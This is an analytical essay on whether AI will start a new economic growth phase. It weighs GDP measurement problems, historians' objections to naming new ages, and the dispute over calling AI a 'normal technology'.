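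Spending on AI is easier to see than its benefits. Fortune (2025) reports that, by the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation, investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. Furman warned that the economy would probably still have grown without the boom. He said interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and other industries might have made up about half of the difference.

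Investment figures also overstate the effect on GDP when companies import the equipment. If a company spends $100 on a data centre, $70 of it on imported chips, investment rises by $100 but GDP by only $30, because statisticians subtract imports. Building data centres raises GDP even if they are never used, so the increase is not evidence that AI makes anyone more productive.

These figures fit the continuity case, but they would also fit the early stage of a much larger change. The three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues barely diverge until after 2027, so weak results in 2026 would be expected under any of them. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly capabilities improve and spread, and how much they raise productivity where people use them.

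### What GDP leaves out

AI could also improve people's lives without raising GDP much. Consumers use many chatbots for free, and GDP largely excludes the value of free services, according to the research organisation RAND. If statisticians also miss improvements in a product's quality, they overstate inflation and understate real growth.

The value of science is particularly hard to measure in GDP. Statisticians usually value a company's own research at what it costs. A proof that AI agents find using a few million dollars of computing therefore adds at most a few million dollars to GDP, however mathematicians later use it. If the next proof costs a tenth as much, the measured contribution of mathematics may even fall.

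The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) says GDP can also overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts huge spending on equipment at once, and understate the wider gains in productivity. Companies often record the cost of training a model or refining a dataset as a running expense, although the result may be useful for years.

Better statistics could in principle fix most of these omissions. Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* describes a problem that they could not fix. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in different goods, weighted by how much people currently spend on each. This causes a problem because people divide their spending differently as they get richer. Suppose someone with 100 dollars needs 90 dollars' worth of food and spends the other 10 on gadgets. Eventually both food and gadgets become ten times cheaper, and the person ends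 up with the same amount of each whichever price falls first. Measured growth, however, depends on the order. If gadgets get cheaper first, they make up only 10 percent of spending when their price falls, and measured real income rises less than threefold over the whole period. If food gets cheaper first, gadgets make up 91 percent of spending by the time their price falls, and measured real income rises about 18-fold.

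Comparisons between rich and poor countries, or between 1900 and 2000, usually remain valid despite this problem. Comparisons between possible futures may not, and Trammell thinks we should often prefer the future in which GDP grows more slowly. Amodei and Moll could therefore expect the same inventions over the next 15 years but disagree about growth because they expect them in a different order.

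## Is it sound to declare a new historical age?

Amodei and Moll disagree about a growth rate, which statisticians will eventually be able to check. Some historians and sociologists have a more basic objection to the habit of announcing a new age while supposedly living through its beginning. Several of their arguments are strong, but they can discredit the name "new age" without weakening the forecast that both the typical rate of growth and the typical constraint on it will change.

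### Ages get their names afterwards

In the 1790s everyone in England knew about the revolution in France. Wrigley argues in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that ordinary people would have been astonished to learn that they were living through another revolution at home, which later generations would consider far more important.

Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, find that French, Belgian and German writers were the first to speak of an "industrial revolution", starting around 1799. English historians adopted the term much later, largely through Arnold Toynbee's lectures, published in 1884, a century after the first cotton boom. People living through the period also missed a good deal of what was happening. Before the first census in 1801, a significant minority of educated people believed the population was stagnant or shrinking, when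 it was growing fast.

But some contemporaries did notice the Industrial Revolution. In 1789 the journalist William Combe wrote that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain" (quoted in Hardy, 2016, *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*). In 1807 the poet Robert Southey ranked the steam engine almost as high as printing.

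People were announcing revolutions of many kinds. *Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions* (Corfield, 2014) collects eighteenth-century examples from trade, road travel and country manners. One clergyman saw "revolutionary principles" at work when women made advances to men in Bath. With so many claims of revolution, a reader in 1807 could not easily have known that the steam engine belonged in a different class. Southey listed it alongside higher taxes and new canals, and left out vaccination and the early experiments with electricity.

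In 1965, the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined a chronicler who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it perfectly. He argued that even this chronicler could not judge how important the events of their own time are, because that depends on what those events lead to.

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and three colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can tell at the time which events historians will later consider important. It used nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, and estimated how important each had seemed at the time from its secrecy, urgency and handling instructions. It then checked which cables government historians had chosen, decades later, for the official record of foreign policy. In the test year, 1979, the historians had chosen 168. The markings identified 770 cables as important, but only 17 of them were among the 168, which is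 still about forty times better than picking at random. A computer model that also used the text of the cables selected 200, of which 27 were among the 168. One cable the model missed concerned a policy against hiring gay people, which looked like routine administration in 1979.

Diplomatic cables are a poor substitute for technologies, but the result supports Danto's argument about labels. It matters less for claims about growth, because economic growth between now and 2050 will not depend on what historians in 2100 find interesting. However, nobody can confirm that a rise in growth is lasting until enough time has passed. Wrigley argues that the real puzzle of the Industrial Revolution is why growth did not stop, since earlier spurts had always run into a shortage of land.

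### The record of announced ages

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power now supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, but it is not free. Even if Strauss had been right, the atomic age might not have been a growth phase. Americans spend roughly 2 percent of national income on electricity, so making it free would at first have raised output by about 2 percent, by the same arithmetic as for free software. Any further gain would have had to come from new uses.

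A recent example is the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which Klaus Schwab announced at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2016. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Moll describes a formula for such announcements, in which a writer lists 7 to 15 impressive technologies, declares they are converging as never before, predicts they will transform every part of life, and compares them with steam, electricity and the computer.

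Moll (2023), in *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a 'Fourth Industrial Revolution'*, examines the technologies one by one and finds that none is new. The first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in 1961. The "internet of things" goes back at least to the early 1980s, when staff at Carnegie Mellon University wired up a vending machine so they could check from their desks whether it had cold drinks. AI research began in the 1950s. Moll regards all of this as continuing a computer revolution that started in the 1960s.

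This is a weak argument, because an old technology can have new effects. Steam would fail the same test, because Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, about half a century before the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution. Moll also wrote the article before ChatGPT appeared, when it was much easier to describe progress in AI as gradual.

Moll's other test is better. By this test, an industrial revolution must change work, social life, politics and the world economy together, and Moll finds no such change beyond what computers had already begun. Productivity data support this finding. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon found no break in American total factor productivity after the one around 1930, in data that run to 2022. Neither the atomic age nor Schwab's revolution appears as a break, though the data cover only six years of Schwab's.

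Edward Tenner remarks in the London Review of Books' *The Shock of the Old* that the popular media have been reporting unprecedented change for at least a century. Suppose that only one announced age in 20 turns out to be real. Evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the age is real than if it is not would then raise the probability from 5 percent to about 34 percent. The poor record is therefore a good reason to ask for more evidence about AI, but it cannot replace looking at that evidence, since someone who dismissed every revolution announced in the eighteenth century would have been wrong about cotton.

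### Old machines and exaggerated breaks

David Edgerton's book *The Shock of the Old* criticises histories that discuss each technology only around the time of its invention. Such histories cover electricity in the 1890s but ignore it in the 1990s, when people used far more of it. In an interview with OUP, Edgerton says that the use of horses for power on American farms peaked around 1915. According to OUP Canada, corrugated iron hardly appears in stories of progress but became a very important building material in poor countries, while the much more famous Concorde was a costly failure.

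Edgerton also argues that most technologies have alternatives. If a railway carries a load for ten dollars and a canal would have carried it for twelve, the railway saves only two dollars. The same reasoning applies to machine researchers. The contribution of the Navier–Stokes proof depends partly on how soon people would have found one anyway, and at least one other team was already working with the same method.

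Growth can speed up while old technology remains in use. It rose during the Industrial Revolution even though, as Riello and O'Brien note, many British workers used much the same tools as their Tudor ancestors, and wood, water, wind and animals remained important sources of power. Edgerton's case therefore counts against a name like "the age of AI", which suggests that one technology explains a whole period. It weakens the growth claim only where the old methods are weak links, so that the new ones cannot raise output much without them.

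The sociologist Mike Savage, who published *Against Epochalism* in 2009, is more concerned with the people who write about ages. Carrigan (2022), in *The temporal ontology of modernity*, quotes Savage's later definition of epochalism as bundling a period together under one overarching term, which then gives the period its coherence. Carrigan (2017), in *Epochal theorising and business bullshit*, also quotes Savage's complaint that social scientists have declared the world globalised, post-modern, neo-liberal and "informationalised", in an "almost constant agitation" to detect the next great change.

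Declaring a new historical age easily leads to exaggeration. Once writers have a name for the age, they tend to see every change as an example of it and leave out whatever stayed the same. Tenner mentions that hype can also help win research grants and affect share prices, which gives people a practical incentive to exaggerate.

According to Hardy's history of the term "industrial revolution", the story of a sudden break in the late eighteenth century fits Manchester well but not Birmingham, where industry was older. Free traders liked the story because it linked success to open competition, while factory reformers wanted to show what the new mills were doing to workers. Both groups drew attention away from the slow growth of manufacturing in earlier centuries, which economic historians have since tried to measure.

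Still, the exaggerated accounts had some basis, since English growth did speed up. A growth phase also requires much less change than the kind of age Savage criticises, because family life, religion and politics could all stay as they were. Savage's warning is most useful when someone treats one change as evidence of another, for example by citing a machine-made mathematical proof as a sign that GDP is about to grow much faster.

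### Who chose the path, and who gains?

Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. Naming a new age encourages this belief. If an age of AI is arriving whatever people do, a decision to replace a call centre's staff looks inevitable, and nobody has to defend it. The Independent's *The Shock of the Old, by David Edgerton* makes the related criticism that histories of technology favour "inevitability over choice". Moll goes further and argues that Schwab's slogan serves the economic elites who meet at Davos by presenting a troubled world order as the start of something exciting.

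An age can also look different depending on where people live. Moll cites the sociologist Manuel Castells, who found that countries able to adopt digital systems grew faster while the others fell further behind. In an earlier age, the cotton that made Lancashire's mills famous came from slave plantations.

Average world growth can hide large differences between countries. Suppose that countries producing a fifth of the world's output grow by 12 percent a year because of AI, and the rest continue at 2 percent. World growth is then 4 percent, twice the rate without AI, although four-fifths of the world economy is growing no faster than before. A forecast of world growth should therefore include a forecast of where the growth will happen.

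None of this makes the growth claim false, because growth can be unfair and still happen. The models behind the claim also describe what happens if companies build enough chips, invest enough in machines and let AI systems do the research, and people can decide otherwise. But the objection applies to some extent to forecasters as well as slogan-writers, because a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. As Tenner puts it, a project may fail even with good support, but it will not succeed if it is overlooked. If investors believe that AI will transform growth, they will pay for the data centres it needs to do so.

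### Judging in advance

People who expect a new phase can reasonably reply to the historians that a government has to decide whether to prepare for a new age before it arrives, while a historian can wait a century to name it. The government does not need to be certain to act. A precaution that costs 1 billion dollars and would save 20 billion in a sudden acceleration is worth taking whenever the chance of that acceleration is above 5 percent.

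This reasoning works only for precautions that would help. The law professor Paul Ohm, writing in Jotwell in June 2026, summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new laws against the catastrophic risks of far more advanced AI would be premature, because they would aim at the wrong targets. That worry is reasonable for detailed rules about machines that don't exist yet, but it applies less to general preparations, such as collecting better data on automation. Some preparations would also be harmful if the forecast were wrong. For example, a country that stopped training teachers because it expected machines to replace them would have too few teachers if the machines didn't.

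The slogan "We are entering the age of intelligence" is compatible with any outcome, so it can't be tested. A forecast can be much more precise. Wrigley's essay for VoxEU defines the Industrial Revolution by growth of at least 1.4 percent a year, enough to double output every 50 years or less. Someone in 1750 could have predicted growth at that rate, and later generations could have checked the prediction.

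Checking would take many years, though. Suppose growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year. A four-year average is then uncertain by about 0.75 points, so a rise from 3 to 5 percent would be noticeable fairly soon. But the American computer boom lasted about ten years before productivity growth fell back, so after four years of faster growth we still could not tell a boom from a new phase. Evidence that the constraint had changed might come sooner.

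### Machine discoveries with 3 percent growth

Suppose that by 2040 machines make nearly all discoveries in mathematics and software, yet world output grows by 3 percent a year. Whether this is a new phase depends on which of the four meanings one has in mind:

| Meaning of "new phase" | Does the 2040 case qualify? |
|---|---|
| A lasting rise in the growth rate | No |
| A change in what limits growth | Impossible to tell from these facts |
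| A change in who makes the discoveries | Yes in two fields, but not in research as a whole |
| A new general-purpose technology | Probably |

Growth of 3 percent would be slower than the world's average between 2000 and 2019, so it would not mark a break from the past. AI could still have contributed to that growth. If growth would otherwise have fallen to 1.5 percent as the supply of human researchers ran short, AI would have doubled it, but the historical series would show only the old pattern continuing.

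The second answer requires more information. One could compare what a million extra workers would add to output with what the same wages would add if spent on power stations and computers. If the workers would add far more, human labour is still the scarce input. If they would add almost nothing, labour is no longer the scarce input, even though growth has not changed.

Software is the main reason for the "probably" in the last row. Nearly every industry uses it, and better software would lead to inventions in many industries. New theorems, however many, would not count if nobody applied them.

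The 2040 case is not a growth phase, because a growth phase requires a new rate as well as a new constraint. A historian of mathematics could still reasonably call it a new age of mathematics. The case also would not rule out faster growth later. England already got half its energy from coal in 1700, when productivity was growing by only a few percent a decade. But anyone who argues in 2040 that faster growth is still coming should also name a date by which growth must have risen, because otherwise no amount of ordinary growth could count against the claim.

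### Is "normal technology" a misnomer?

Some arguments about AI are mostly about words. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "normal technology" annoys many readers, including some who find their forecast plausible. These readers wouldn't call it normal for a chief executive to leave most big decisions to an AI system, even if that took decades to happen. Ohm expects the phrase to cause "constructive misinterpretation", but likes it anyway because it counters exaggerated claims.

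Two people could both expect AI to do most office work by 2050, with economic growth of 3 percent a year and humans still in charge. One might call this normal because institutions had time to adjust, as they did with electricity. The other might call it abnormal because AI would be doing managers' thinking, which electricity never did. Since they expect the same future, no statistic could settle their disagreement.

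Economic historians have had a similar dispute over the term "industrial revolution". Cameron calls it a misnomer with no scientific basis, but objects only to the name, not to the process of industrialisation. Wrigley agrees that both words are somewhat misleading, but thinks it is too late to replace them. Historians who disagree about the term can still measure coal, wages and output.

The word "normal" does have practical effects. Ohm thinks it rightly puts the burden of proof on people who claim that the coming decades will be unlike anything before. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, but a poor one for deciding on precautions, which can be worth taking against an unlikely event. The label also stands for some predictions, including slow adoption and continued human control. Someone who expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly in the next few years would disagree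 with Narayanan and Kapoor about the future whatever name they chose.

Using the same word can also hide disagreements. Ohm, like Narayanan and Kapoor, calls AI normal, but thinks they rely too much on making society resilient and should pay more attention to the few companies and investors who stand to gain the most power.
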